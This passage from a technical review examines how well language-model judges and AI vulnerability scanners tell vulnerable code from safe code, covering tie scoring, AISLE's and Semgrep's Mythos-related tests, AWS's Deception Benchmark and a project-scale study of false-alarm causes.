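Removing the criterion lowered accuracy far more for security than for correctness, where the Nemo judge's score rose slightly. Without a criterion, a judge's verdict probably depends mainly on whether the code works. A general criterion restored most or all of the lost accuracy, so for these judges it was nearly as good as a specific one.

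Comments in the test code had almost no effect on the judges' accuracy on security. The Nemo judge got one more pair right and the Mistral-7B judge got three fewer. On correctness, however, Nemo got about 26 fewer of the 660 pairs right and Mistral-7B about 41 fewer.

Comments in the training data did more harm to the Mistral-7B judge, which then chose the vulnerable code 43 times instead of 17. Removing the comments from the test code only reduced this to 41, so most of the harm came from training. The Nemo judge did not have this problem on security, and with only two models it is hard to say which result is typical.

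CodeJudgeBench suggests the opposite for correctness. The average accuracy of 12 judges fell from 70.3% to 69.3% when Jiang and colleagues removed the comments, and rose to 71.4% when they showed the complete answer with its surrounding text. The difference between the benchmarks may come from who wrote the solutions. In CodePrefBench's correctness pairs, people wrote the right solution and a model wrote the wrong one, so the model's confident comments could make bad code look good. In CodeJudgeBench, models wrote both answers, and comments could help a judge follow either one.

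### Strict instructions and the scoring of ties

More detailed instructions can also create ties. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) studied judges that give too much credit to answers with citations. Their test used answers to factual and financial questions, not code, and allowed the judge to declare a tie. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 preferred a vaguer answer with citations to a more specific one without them in 50.5% of cases. Stricter prompts, which told the judge to ignore citations, reduced that share to zero.

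In another set of 100 pairs, both answers reached the right conclusion, but the one with citations left out a step. Two people independently agreed that the complete answer was better in 91 of the pairs, yet under the stricter prompts the judges called some of these pairs tied. The judges still got at least 93.0% right when one answer was plainly wrong, so these mistakes were easy to overlook. Having the judge rewrite both answers without citations before comparing them avoided most of the mistakes. The judge then chose the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of cases.

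Zhao, Wang and Chen therefore distinguish ties that are correct because the answers are equivalent from ties that reflect a difference too small for people to agree on and ties that hide a real difference. If CodePrefBench's labels are right, every tie on it hides a real difference, yet some models tied often even though they were prompted to choose. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, the side-by-side prompt allowed GPT-5 to declare a tie, but it seldom did. Evidently, whether a prompt allows ties doesn't determine how often a judge declares them.

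Scoring answers separately on a coarse scale produces many ties on code too. When Jiang and colleagues had judges rate each program from one to five, about half of the pairs received equal scores. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, ranked 46.1% of the pairs correctly and 7.3% wrongly, and tied 46.6%. Counting each tie as half correct gives it a score of 69.4%, compared with 76.9% when it saw both programs together. *TrustJudge* (2025) reduces ties by using a finer scale and averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, but a tiny difference between two such averages may mean very little.

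Recent papers still count ties differently. *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale* (2026) judges each pair in both orders and gives each side half a point for a tie. *BayesJudge* (2026) keeps "tie" as a separate label and, after a swap, maps the judge's choice back to the original answers. Its data therefore show whether the judge itself declared the tie.

*Before the Action* (2026) has the judge choose among five verdicts, from "A is significantly better" through a tie to "B is significantly better", and averages the results from both orders. Two opposite verdicts then give the same 0.5 as two ties, so it also records whether the verdicts agreed. To rank the competing models, it uses a statistical model in which ties have a parameter of their own. In the standard form of that model, competitors with strengths $s_1$ and $s_2$ tie with probability

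$$
P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\theta\sqrt{s_1 s_2}}{s_1 + s_2 + \theta\sqrt{s_1 s_2}},
$$

where a larger $\theta$ means more ties overall. With $\theta = 1$, equal competitors tie a third of the time, and if one is 100 times as strong as the other, they tie about 9% of the time.

This method treats a tie as evidence that the competitors are close, which is reasonable when the judge ties mainly on close calls. But Gemini 1.5 Pro declared a tie between SHA-1 and SHA-256, and using verdicts like that one in the formula would make the two appear about equally secure.

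## AISLE's tests of April 2026: a harmless servlet and a patched function

False alarms on safe code became part of a commercial dispute in April 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found serious flaws in widely used software, including a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD. The company gave access only to a group of organisations that would use the model to repair critical software.

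AISLE, whose product uses several models to find flaws, sort them and write fixes, replied the same day. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder Stanislav Fort argued that small, cheap models can recover much of the same analysis, and that the advantage lies in the system around a model, which picks out code to inspect and checks the results. AISLE sells such a system, so Fort had an interest in this conclusion, just as Anthropic had an interest in presenting Mythos as exceptional.

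Fort gave the models short pieces of code in single requests, without tools. One piece was a harmless Java program, and the others were flawed functions from FreeBSD and OpenBSD that Anthropic had used to show what Mythos could do.

### A query that never receives the user's input

The Java program is a servlet, which answers requests from web browsers. It comes from a well-known set of exercises by OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. These are the lines that matter, where `param` holds text from the user:

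```java
valuesList.add("safe");
valuesList.add(param);
valuesList.add("moresafe");
valuesList.remove(0);
bar = valuesList.get(1);
String sql = "SELECT * from USERS where USERNAME='foo' and PASSWORD='" + bar + "'";
```

The last line pastes `bar` into an SQL query, which looks like textbook SQL injection. Whether it is one depends on what `bar` contains. Java numbers the items in a list from zero:

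| Step | Item 0 | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add "safe" | "safe" | | |
| Add `param` | "safe" | `param` | |
| Add "moresafe" | "safe" | `param` | "moresafe" |
| Remove item 0 | `param` | "moresafe" | |

Removing the first item moves the others down by one. `get(1)` therefore returns the fixed text "moresafe", and the user's input never reaches the query. The code is safe only by luck, though. If a programmer deleted the `remove` line as pointless, `get(1)` would return the user's text and the program would be open to SQL injection.

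Fort's appendix lists 33 models:

| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| Right every time | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 |
| Right in some runs | Qwen3 32B (3 of 4), o4-mini (1 of 3) |
| Partly right or borderline | Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 |
| Unclear | GPT-5.4 Pro |
| Wrong every time | 20 others, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, all three GPT-4.1 models, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and GPT-OSS-120b |

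Fort describes this as close to inverse scaling, meaning that small models did better than large ones. The full list gives little support for that. GPT-OSS-20b beat the larger GPT-OSS-120b, but Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash are also small versions, and all three failed. DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, was right in all four of its runs. Opus 4.6, GPT-OSS-20b and Kimi K2 have only one listed result each, and o4-mini's record shows that a single success can mean little.

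The wrong answers have different causes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 traced the list but misread it, stating that `get(1)` returns `param`. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a similar mistake when it claimed that both snippets called `exec`. GPT-OSS-120b worked through the list and still called the code critically vulnerable. In a preliminary study, Liu and Gao found that their models almost never misread the local structure of a program, and concluded that the models erred in judgment. Their conclusion fits GPT-OSS-120b's answer but not Sonnet 4.5's.

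### A correct trace under a false headline

Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly worked out that `bar` is "moresafe", but its answer opened with a warning of critical SQL injection. Fort marks it "borderline" in the appendix but counts it as a pass elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4 also noted "moresafe" but still rated the code a high risk, and Fort marks that answer wrong. The marks evidently depend on how prominent the correct trace was in the answer, a standard that is hard to apply consistently. One of the 13 Anthropic models passes under a strict reading, and five pass if borderline and partial answers count.

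Marking the trace and the verdict separately would be better. Sonnet 4.6's trace was right, but its verdict was a false attribution, because a developer would take "critical" to mean that an attacker can use the flaw now.

Some warning was appropriate, since pasting text into a query is a recognised weakness even where nobody can exploit it. OpenAI's o3 put it well: "Safe by accident; one refactor and you are vulnerable." A developer who read that answer would replace the query with a parameterised one at a convenient time, but might drop other work to do so after reading Sonnet 4.6's headline.

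*AI agents vs code vulnerabilities* scores real flaws in a similar two-part way. Its author had 15 models review a project of about 350,000 lines and recorded whether each model found a known flaw and whether it presented that flaw as the main problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 found the flaw in all three runs but put less important matters first every time. The author considers this worse than missing the flaw entirely, because the report looks competent but directs the reader to the wrong work. Sonnet 4.6 instead buried its finding that the code was safe, so the likely result is wasted effort rather than an open flaw.

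### The FreeBSD function before and after its repair

The FreeBSD function is part of the system's support for sharing files over a network. It assembles a message header in a 128-byte memory buffer. Eight four-byte fields take up 32 bytes, which leaves 96. The function then copies in a credential from the network, whose length the sender states. The old code never compared that length with the space left, so a long credential would run past the end of the buffer. The patch adds a check that rejects any credential over 96 bytes.

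Fort at first reported only that all eight models he tried had found the flaw in the old code. Chase Brower then pointed out on X that GPT-OSS-20b also reported a vulnerability in the repaired version. Fort called this a fair test, and on 9 April added results for both versions, with three runs of each:

| Model | Found the flaw in the old code | Passed the new code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
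| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Together the six models had a recall of 100% and a specificity of 33%. PrimeVul's pairs had already shown this failure, but here the models had clearly understood the original flaw and were wrong about whether the repair worked. In Fort's first test, most of them correctly calculated that 96 bytes were left. Fort praised DeepSeek R1's figure of 88 as the most precise, but eight four-byte fields leave 96, which is also the limit in the repair.

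They most often argued that the length might be negative and so pass the check. A program can read the same bits as a signed or an unsigned number. Thirty-two ones mean 4,294,967,295 if unsigned and −1 if signed. If a program compared a signed length with 96, −1 would pass, and the copying function might then read the same bits as more than four billion. The argument sounds expert because bugs of this kind exist.

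It is wrong here for two reasons. FreeBSD declares the length as unsigned, so it can't be negative. And even if it were signed, the check compares it with a value from C's `sizeof` operator, which is unsigned, and C converts the signed number before such a comparison:

$$
-1 \;\longrightarrow\; 2^{32} - 1 = 4{,}294{,}967{,}295 > 96.
$$

The check would therefore reject it, and on a 64-bit system the converted number is even larger. The declaration is in a separate file, so a judge given only the function could reasonably flag the type as unknown. But a claim that the check fails would be unjustified, because the conversion rule is part of the C language.

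*Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports a simpler version of this mistake. In the system it describes, several models examine code and another verifies their findings. They examined a function whose patch made it stop when a value was too large, but gave that check too little weight and flagged the arithmetic after it. The verifier did not reject the alert. The system caught all 132 vulnerable samples in the test, but it also flagged 90% of the safe integer-overflow samples. The models in Fort's test instead gave a specific reason why the check would fail, and a developer needs to know C well to refute it.

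### The flaw that Qwen3 32B called harmless

On these tests Qwen3 32B looks like one of the better judges of safe code. It got the servlet right in three runs out of four and passed the repaired FreeBSD function in two out of three. It also found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs, so it doesn't simply approve everything. The OpenBSD function has a subtler flaw, involving numbers that start again from zero after reaching their maximum. Fort's prompt suggested considering this, but Qwen3 32B's answer still called the code "robust to such scenarios."

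### Objections and AISLE's replies

Critics objected that Fort had already done the hard part by isolating the right function. A commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, an online discussion of the article, compared the task to telling a needle from a single straw. Fort accepts that the results are an upper bound on what the models would find in a fully automatic scan, but replies that a well-designed system would narrow the search to isolated functions anyway. His reply is reasonable for missed flaws, but isolation may have made false alarms harder to avoid, because the models could not look up how FreeBSD declares the length.

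The prompts also contained hints, and the one for FreeBSD explained that the length came from a network packet. Fort concedes that the wording probably encouraged the models to look for vulnerabilities, which would raise detection in the old code and false alarms in the new. *System Over Model, Tested*, by the security researcher clearbluejar, reports a partial check in which five local model set-ups received both versions of the code without hints. Four told them apart, including GPT-OSS-20b, which had failed on the new code in all three of Fort's runs.

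Three runs are too few to rank the models. A model that wrongly flagged the patched code one time in five would still judge it safe three times in a row about half the time. Gemma 4 31B, the one set-up that failed clearbluejar's test, judged the patched code safe in all six reruns. It also once missed the flaw in the unpatched code because it described a length check that wasn't there, but it found the flaw in all 17 reruns. Fort bases his claim that there is no stable best model for security on rankings that change from task to task, but with so few runs the rankings would change somewhat even if the models were equally good.

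Fort thinks the servlet was almost certainly in the large models' training data, which makes their correct answers less impressive and their errors more surprising. A bigger limitation is that Fort reports no test on a vulnerable version of the servlet, so a judge that called all code safe would have passed.

Fort responded that the false alarms show why the surrounding system matters. The commenters noted that he had not demonstrated such a system, and he soon published one, a simple scanner called nano-analyzer. It has a model describe a file, look for flaws in it, and then review each finding several times while searching the rest of the project. In *System Over Model*, Fort tested the scanner with several models, this time giving them the whole FreeBSD file of 1,653 lines. GPT-OSS-20b passed the patched code in all three runs, up from none, but found the flaw in the unpatched code in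 only two. Qwen3 32B found the flaw only once and passed the patched code no more often than before. GPT-OSS-120b again made no mistakes.

The scanner's scores on the new code use a more lenient rule, which counted a run as correct if it reported nothing related to the repaired flaw, even if it raised other false alarms. These can be numerous. When clearbluejar ran the scanner with Gemma 4 31B on about 50 FreeBSD files, 30 findings survived the scanner's review, and only one was a real defect. The same model then checked whether an attacker could reach each supposed flaw, and this additional step cut the 30 to five. So Fort was right that the system can remove many false alarms, but the scanner he published doesn't do most of that filtering.

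### Semgrep's test on whole files

Semgrep, which sells a code scanner and so has its own interest in the question, repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports eight runs for each of five models, with a short prompt to find the vulnerability. The models received either the whole file or just the function with the flaw. The table shows how many of the eight runs gave the right function as the main finding:

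| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 3 or 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0 | 7 | 1 | 8 |

With the whole file, only 3 runs out of 80 put the right function first. In seven of its eight runs on the FreeBSD file, Opus 4.6 did reach the right function, but only after starting with a wrong finding. (DeepSeek's figure for the FreeBSD function is uncertain because Semgrep's tables disagree with each other, and its text reports no successes at all.)

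The function-only results overstate how well the models found flaws, because a model that is shown a single function and asked to find its vulnerability can hardly name the wrong function. Gemini 3.1 Pro got all its credit on FreeBSD for naming the function, without explaining the mechanism. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each gave part of the mechanism in all eight runs, which is stronger evidence that they had found the flaw.

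One of DeepSeek's answers on OpenBSD was the reverse of Sonnet 4.6's on the servlet. It described all three parts of the flaw but concluded, "The code is safe." The answer got full marks on an automatic count of key terms, and Semgrep's researchers noticed the false conclusion only when they looked further.

Public models had less difficulty with whole projects in Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models*, which reports that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both found the FreeBSD flaw when they worked through the code in pieces with a coding agent, a program that lets a model search and read files by itself. Only Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw, succeeding three out of three times according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. It had missed this flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs, so how a system divides up the code evidently matters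 a great deal.

Semgrep agrees with Fort on that point and recommends using conventional tools to find suspicious places before asking a model about them. The companies disagree about what the rediscoveries prove. Semgrep's founder argues in *Mythos* (2026) that finding a known flaw again means little unless the rate of false alarms is known. The objection is sound, but it also applies to Semgrep's own experiment, because Semgrep never showed its models the repaired functions and wrote its prompt on the assumption that a vulnerability was there.

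### Later models on similar code

Nobody appears to have published results on the servlet for the leading models of late 2026. The closest substitute is the Deception Benchmark from Amazon Web Services (AWS), released in September 2026 and described in AWS's *The state of AI for security*. It has 9,695 scored samples, about half of them vulnerable and half safe. The safe ones look dangerous but contain something that closes the gap, such as a parameterised query. One prompt simply asked for a verdict, and another asked the model to prove that the flaw was exploitable:

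| Model | Direct question: safe code flagged | Flaws missed | Proof required: safe code flagged | Flaws missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3% | 0.1% | 42.7% | 7.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.5% | 5.2% | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 1.5% | 10.1% | 33.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 0.9% | 58.6% | 23.1% |

Opus 4.6 traced Fort's servlet correctly, but that was a poor guide to its general behaviour, since it flagged more than 90% of the benchmark's safe samples when asked directly. Opus 5 did much better, but GPT-5.6 Sol flagged more safe code than the older GPT-5.4. Asking for proof made all 12 models in the benchmark raise fewer false alarms but miss more flaws.

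These rates would overstate those for ordinary code, because AWS discarded samples that leading models judged correctly with ease. The test also measures only a single pass. AWS doubts that extra passes would help much, since they mostly repeat the same judgment and no crash or failed test can confirm that code is safe. That doubt is fair for systems that merely ask again, but a system can also give the model facts it lacked the first time. This should correct the false argument about FreeBSD, because a text search for the declaration of the length would show that it is unsigned.

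A later test of Mythos counted false alarms. In August 2026, *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, by Evans, Paxton-Fear and colleagues, reported Semgrep's results on a flaw in which a program hands out a record without checking that the user is allowed to see it. People reviewed all 275 labels by hand. Mythos had a precision of 80.0% but found only 20 of the 144 real flaws.

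A study by the security company Echo also gives some support to Fort's claim that no model is best at everything. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that Echo ran Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on the same three open-source projects. After Echo removed duplicates, false alarms and other unusable reports from the 446 findings, 121 possible flaws remained. Only one was reported by all three models, and 100 were each reported by only one model. Some of this disagreement may be due to chance, as it was for Gemma 4 31B, and measuring how much would require running each model several times.

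## Scans of whole projects: where the false alarms come from

Suppose that a judge gives a verdict on every function in a project with 10,000 functions, 20 of which are vulnerable. Its recall is 90% and its specificity is 95%, a combination that no judge in the PrimeVul tests came near. It flags 18 of the vulnerable functions, but it also flags 5% of the 9,980 safe ones, which makes 499 false alarms. Its precision is

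$$
\frac{18}{18 + 499} \approx 3.5\%,
$$

so a developer has to read about 29 warnings for each real flaw.

The same judge would have a precision of about 95% on a benchmark where half of the functions are vulnerable. Better recall would hardly help in the project, because a judge that found all 20 flaws at the same specificity would still have a precision of 3.9%. For half of the original judge's warnings to be true, it could flag at most 18 safe functions, which requires a specificity of 99.8%.

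Tools that scan whole projects usually pick out suspicious places first and examine only those, instead of asking a model about every function. This avoids many pointless questions, but a tool that picks the wrong places will raise false alarms about code that has nothing to do with security.

### Eleven tools on 24 projects

The most detailed evidence comes from university researchers who don't sell a scanner. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues ran eleven tools on 24 open-source projects and parts of projects, including Jenkins, Vim and sections of the Linux kernel. They published the study in January 2026 and later revised and expanded it.

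Five of the tools are research systems built around a language model: RepoAudit, KNighter, IRIS, LLMDFA and INFERROI. Two are general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.4) and Anthropic's Claude Code (running Sonnet 4.6). The other four are conventional static analysers. The researchers ran each research system twice, once with its original model and once with GPT-5.4.

Many of these tools look for a path from a source, where outside data enters the program, to a sink, such as a database query, where that data could do harm. For memory flaws, they look instead for the places where a program obtains memory and should release it. Li and colleagues call all these places program points.

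Two of the researchers first spent more than 150 hours examining 355 warnings by hand and drew up a list of causes of false alarms. Codex then labelled the remaining warnings as true or false and sorted the false ones by cause. Out of 6,442 warnings, 5,896 (91.5%) were false. When the team checked samples of Codex's labels, 94.4% of 621 true-or-false labels and 87.8% of 425 cause labels were correct.

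By these labels, 9 of Codex's 44 warnings were false, giving it a precision of 80%, and 103 of Claude Code's 131 were false, giving it a precision of 21%. Codex made about 32 tool calls, such as searches and file reads, per warning, and Claude Code made about 21. Li and colleagues think the additional checking helps explain the difference in precision, though the two agents also ran on different models. Claude Code cost less than Codex per warning ($1.77 against $2.93), but it cost about $8.30 per real flaw, more than twice as much as Codex.

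Codex was one of the tools being compared and also labelled the warnings as true or false, so its score needs some caution. The researchers checked up to five true and five false labels for each tool on each project. Codex never raised more than three warnings on a Java project, so under this rule a person would have checked all 22 of its Java warnings. But an overall accuracy of 94.4% doesn't rule out some leniency in how Codex labelled its own findings.

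### Wrong starting points, missing context and misread code

The causes of false alarms fall into four main groups. A tool may choose the wrong program point, treating a harmless operation as a source or a sink. It may miss context because it doesn't follow the code into another function or file. It may get the control flow wrong and assume an order of execution that can't occur. Or it may misread the right code, for example by overlooking a check that makes a value safe.

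| Tool | False alarms | Wrong program point | Missing context | Wrong control flow | Misread code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 103 | 42% | 19% | 15% | 24% |
| Codex | 9 | 33% | 0% | 22% | 33% |
| IRIS | 2,081 | 84% | 5% | 3% | 8% |
| RepoAudit | 780 | 67% | 9% | 11% | 13% |
| INFERROI | 713 | 60% | 18% | under 1% | 21% |
| KNighter | 297 | 79% | 1% | 9% | 11% |
| LLMDFA | 25 | 80% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
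| CodeQL | 704 | 16% | 36% | 16% | 32% |
| SpotBugs | 544 | 65% | 18% | 6% | 10% |
| Semgrep's scanner | 345 | 49% | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Clang Static Analyzer | 295 | 29% | 29% | 18% | 23% |
| All tools | 5,896 | 63% | 15% | 7% | 15% |

The last four tools are the conventional analysers. The counts for the research systems combine both models. In four other cases, three from IRIS and one from Codex, the tool did not follow its instructions, for example by reporting something outside the definition of the weakness.

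One of Claude Code's false alarms shows how missing context misleads a judge. It concerned a supposed memory leak, in which a program obtains memory and never gives it back. In outline, the code works like this:

```text
create_cache(pool):
    pool->handle_cachep = a new cache
    if a later step fails: return an error     (Claude Code's warning)

zs_create_pool():
    if create_cache(pool) fails: go to the error path

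error path:
    zs_destroy_pool(pool)
```

`create_cache` doesn't leak memory, although it seems to when read alone. It can create a cache and then return an error without releasing it, but it stores the cache's location in `pool`, which belongs to the caller, so the program can still release the memory. When `create_cache` fails, the caller goes to its error path and calls `zs_destroy_pool`, which calls `destroy_cache` to release the cache.

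Claude Code could have opened the caller's code, unlike the models in Fort's first tests, which saw only an isolated function. This access didn't help because the agent failed to trace the clean-up code. Acting on the warning could also have introduced a real memory bug. If a developer had released the cache inside `create_cache` and changed nothing else, the error path would have released the same memory a second time.

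A false alarm in the text editor Vim came from a model's mistake about control flow. Vim has two functions with the same name, one for Windows and one for the operating system Haiku, and each build contains only one of them. The model treated two consecutive calls to that name as running the Haiku version first and then the Windows version.

In a Linux sound driver, a model mistook a variable named `new`, which held a small number, for a pointer to newly allocated memory and warned that it might be null. In C++, `new` allocates memory, but the driver is written in C, where the word has no special meaning. The model gave more weight to a familiar name than to what the code did, as also happened in the SecLLMHolmes tests.

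The ranking of these causes changed between versions of the study, so it is less certain than the precise percentages imply. In the first version, the researchers sorted 363 false alarms by hand, taking at most ten warnings per tool and project. Missing context was the most common cause, at 37.5%, while wrong program points caused only 19.0%. The revised count gives more weight to IRIS, which produced over a third of the false alarms. That can't fully explain the change, because wrong program points are now the largest cause, or tied for the largest, for all seven tools that use a language model.

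The sorting rule probably matters more. In the revised version, the labeller checks the program points first and stops at the first fault, so a warning with a wrong sink and missing context counts only as a wrong sink. The table lists the first fault found in each warning, and correcting that fault wouldn't always have prevented the false alarm.

### How many of these are misunderstandings of an API

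Li and colleagues have no separate category for misunderstood library functions, but two of their causes of false alarms include them. One is choosing the wrong program point, as when IRIS treated Java's `Map.put` as a dangerous sink, although it only stores a value in an in-memory table. The other, which falls under "misread code", is overlooking a check, a sanitising function or a release of memory. GPT-4 made this kind of mistake in SecLLMHolmes when it failed to account for how `pymysql` sanitises values.

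These two causes together account for 84% of the false alarms from the seven tools that use a language model and 60% of Claude Code's. API misunderstandings account for at most these shares, because the same categories also include other errors, such as the one about `new`.

Testing IRIS with two different models gives more direct evidence. IRIS asks a language model which functions in a project are sources and sinks, then has CodeQL search for paths between them. With GPT-4, it produced an average of 232 warnings per project, and of the 1,912 that the researchers sampled, 1,870 were false and 42 appeared real. With GPT-5.4, it produced 22 per project, and of 268 warnings, 211 were false and 57 appeared real. The share of false alarms due to wrong program points fell from 88% to 55%, so the newer model was probably better at recognising what functions do.

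A better model didn't help every system. INFERROI looks for files and connections that a program fails to close, and 96% of its warnings were false with either model. When RepoAudit used GPT-5.4, the cause of its false alarms shifted from misreading code to picking the wrong program points.

Conventional analysers also raise false alarms when their rules don't fit a project's API. CodeQL raised 6,345 warnings about possible empty pointers in GPAC, a multimedia package. In 4,827 cases, the program called a function that never returns an empty pointer if programmers follow the project's conventions, which CodeQL's general rule didn't take into account. A language model could in principle infer such conventions from the project, which is one of the main reasons to use one.

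### What the tools missed

Li and colleagues measured recall on 265 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java. The general agents found far more of the 110 C and C++ vulnerabilities than the other tools did. Codex found 66 and Claude Code 65, while CodeQL found 15. RepoAudit found two with GPT-5.4, and KNighter found none with either model.

Precision on this test was 40% for Codex and 27% for Claude Code. Those figures are somewhat too low, because the researchers counted warnings about other real flaws in the same files as false alarms. Recall may be too high, since the vulnerabilities were public and may have been in the models' training data. The researchers also ran each tool only once with each model.

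Most of the agents' misses also involved APIs. In 40 of Codex's 44 misses and 40 of Claude Code's 45, the agent either didn't recognise the role of a relevant function or never examined the place where the program called it. One missed leak involved `nlmsg_new`, a Linux function that allocates memory for a message. Both agents searched the text of a 17,000-plus-line file for functions that allocate memory, but neither identified this one.

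The researchers then gave four tools a complete list of the functions that allocate and release memory, and repeated the test on the 50 known leaks:

| Tool | Leaks found without the list | Leaks found with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 40 | 48 |
| Codex | 34 | 45 |
| CodeQL | 3 | 28 |
| RepoAudit with GPT-5.4 | 0 | 24 |

This is strong evidence that models miss flaws because they lack information about a project's own functions, since the list was the only thing the researchers added. The experiment measured recall, so it doesn't show whether such a list also reduces false alarms. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) suggests that project knowledge does reduce them. It reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks saw a false positive rate of about 30% with Mythos, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5-Cyber, and that the rate fell as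 the company trained the model on the environment it was searching.

### Semgrep's earlier test of Claude Code and Codex

An earlier test, Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), used older versions of the same two agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4 and Codex with o4-mini. They searched 11 open-source Python web applications totaling more than 800,000 lines of code. Semgrep's researchers reviewed all 445 findings by hand and confirmed many of them by testing the running application.

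| Type of flaw | Claude Code: real / reported | Codex: real / reported |
|---|---|---|
| Record handed out without a permission check | 13 / 59 | 0 / 5 |
| Script injected into a web page | 12 / 74 | 0 / 28 |
| Server made to fetch an address of the attacker's choice | 8 / 65 | 8 / 23 |
| Login or permission check bypassed | 6 / 58 | 5 / 37 |
| File opened outside the permitted folder | 5 / 36 | 8 / 17 |
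| SQL injection | 2 / 38 | 0 / 5 |
| All | 46 / 330 | 21 / 115 |

Claude Code's precision was 14% and Codex's was 18%. Semgrep also gives "false positive rates" of 86% and 82%, but these are the shares of reports that were false, not the shares of safe code that the agents flagged. Nobody counted the safe code, so specificity can't be calculated from this test.

Claude Code's precision was lowest for SQL injection. The agent often advised developers to parameterise queries that were already safe. Semgrep treats such advice as a milder kind of false alarm because it can make code sturdier. But in several other cases, the agents tried to fix a nonexistent problem in browser code and broke the program by making it escape its HTML twice.

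The prompt probably increased the number of false alarms. It told the agent that someone had already reported several flaws of a given type and asked it to find, explain and fix them all. If an application had no flaws of that type, any finding would be false. Claude Code's precision on missing permission checks ranged from ten out of ten in one application to none out of seven in another.

Semgrep concluded that the agents' main weakness was following data between functions, which conventional scanners like its own are built to do. Li and colleagues' results only partly support this comparison. On their Java projects, 92.7% of the Semgrep scanner's sampled warnings were false, compared with 81.8% of Claude Code's. Across all projects, missing context caused 27% of the scanner's false alarms and 19% of Claude Code's. But Li and colleagues counted the scanner's warnings equally whatever their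 severity, so a developer who looked only at the serious ones might have seen a smaller share of false alarms.

Some later precision figures are much higher. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Mythos Preview produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. Outside security firms reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%. To match that precision in the invented project with 20 vulnerable functions, a judge with 90% recall could raise no more than about two false alarms across the 9,980 safe functions. The 90.8% figure applies to the other 21,119 candidates only if the reviewed ones were a representative sample.

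### The same scan, five times

On a large project, the list of warnings can change even if the code, the model and the prompt stay the same. Models' answers already varied on single snippets in SecLLMHolmes, and a whole project gives an agent many more choices about where to look. Semgrep repeated a search for missing permission checks three times on one application and got 3, 6 and 11 findings, which only partly overlapped. Its researchers suspect that the agent loses details when it summarises earlier work to save space. Tracking software may also mark a flaw as fixed just because the next scan doesn't report it.

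Snyk (2026) measured this more systematically. It ran five configurations of Claude models five times each on ten small JavaScript applications, for 250 runs in total. Snyk sells a static analyser and used that analyser's 44 findings as the reference. As Snyk points out, the analyser's perfect score therefore does not measure its accuracy, but the repeated runs are still informative.

The models reported 161 distinct findings that were not in the reference set. Of these, 80 appeared in only one of the five runs and 22 appeared in all five. Findings that matched the reference set were much more stable, with 134 of 158 appearing in all five runs.

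The counting rules explain part of this contrast. A report matched the reference if it named the right type of flaw, wherever in the code the model placed it. Unmatched findings from different runs counted as the same only if the type, file and line all agreed, so a model that reported one problem on different lines in two runs would seem to have produced two unstable findings.

The instability also depended heavily on the model. Two configurations of Opus 4.6 produced 11 unmatched findings, and only one of them was limited to a single run. The other 79 single-run findings came from Opus 4.7 and the two configurations of Sonnet 4.6.

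From Snyk's distribution, we can work out how likely an unmatched finding in one run is to appear in another. If a finding appears in $k$ of the five runs, then for each run that contains it, $k-1$ of the other four contain it too. Let $n_k$ be the number of findings that appear in $k$ runs, which is 80, 24, 23, 12 and 22 for $k$ from one to five. The average chance is

$$
\frac{\sum_k n_k\, k\,(k-1)/4}{\sum_k n_k\, k} = \frac{192.5}{355} \approx 54\%.
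$$

A developer who scanned the same small application again would therefore lose nearly half of these reports and get a similar number of new ones.

A finding that appears in every run can still be false. Two SQL injection reports each appeared in all 25 runs on their application, and neither was in the reference set. One involved a function, `dbQuery`, that received a query with user input pasted into it. The function only printed the text and returned an empty list, so there was no database to attack. The function's full code was in the project, but the models apparently judged it by its name and the shape of the query.

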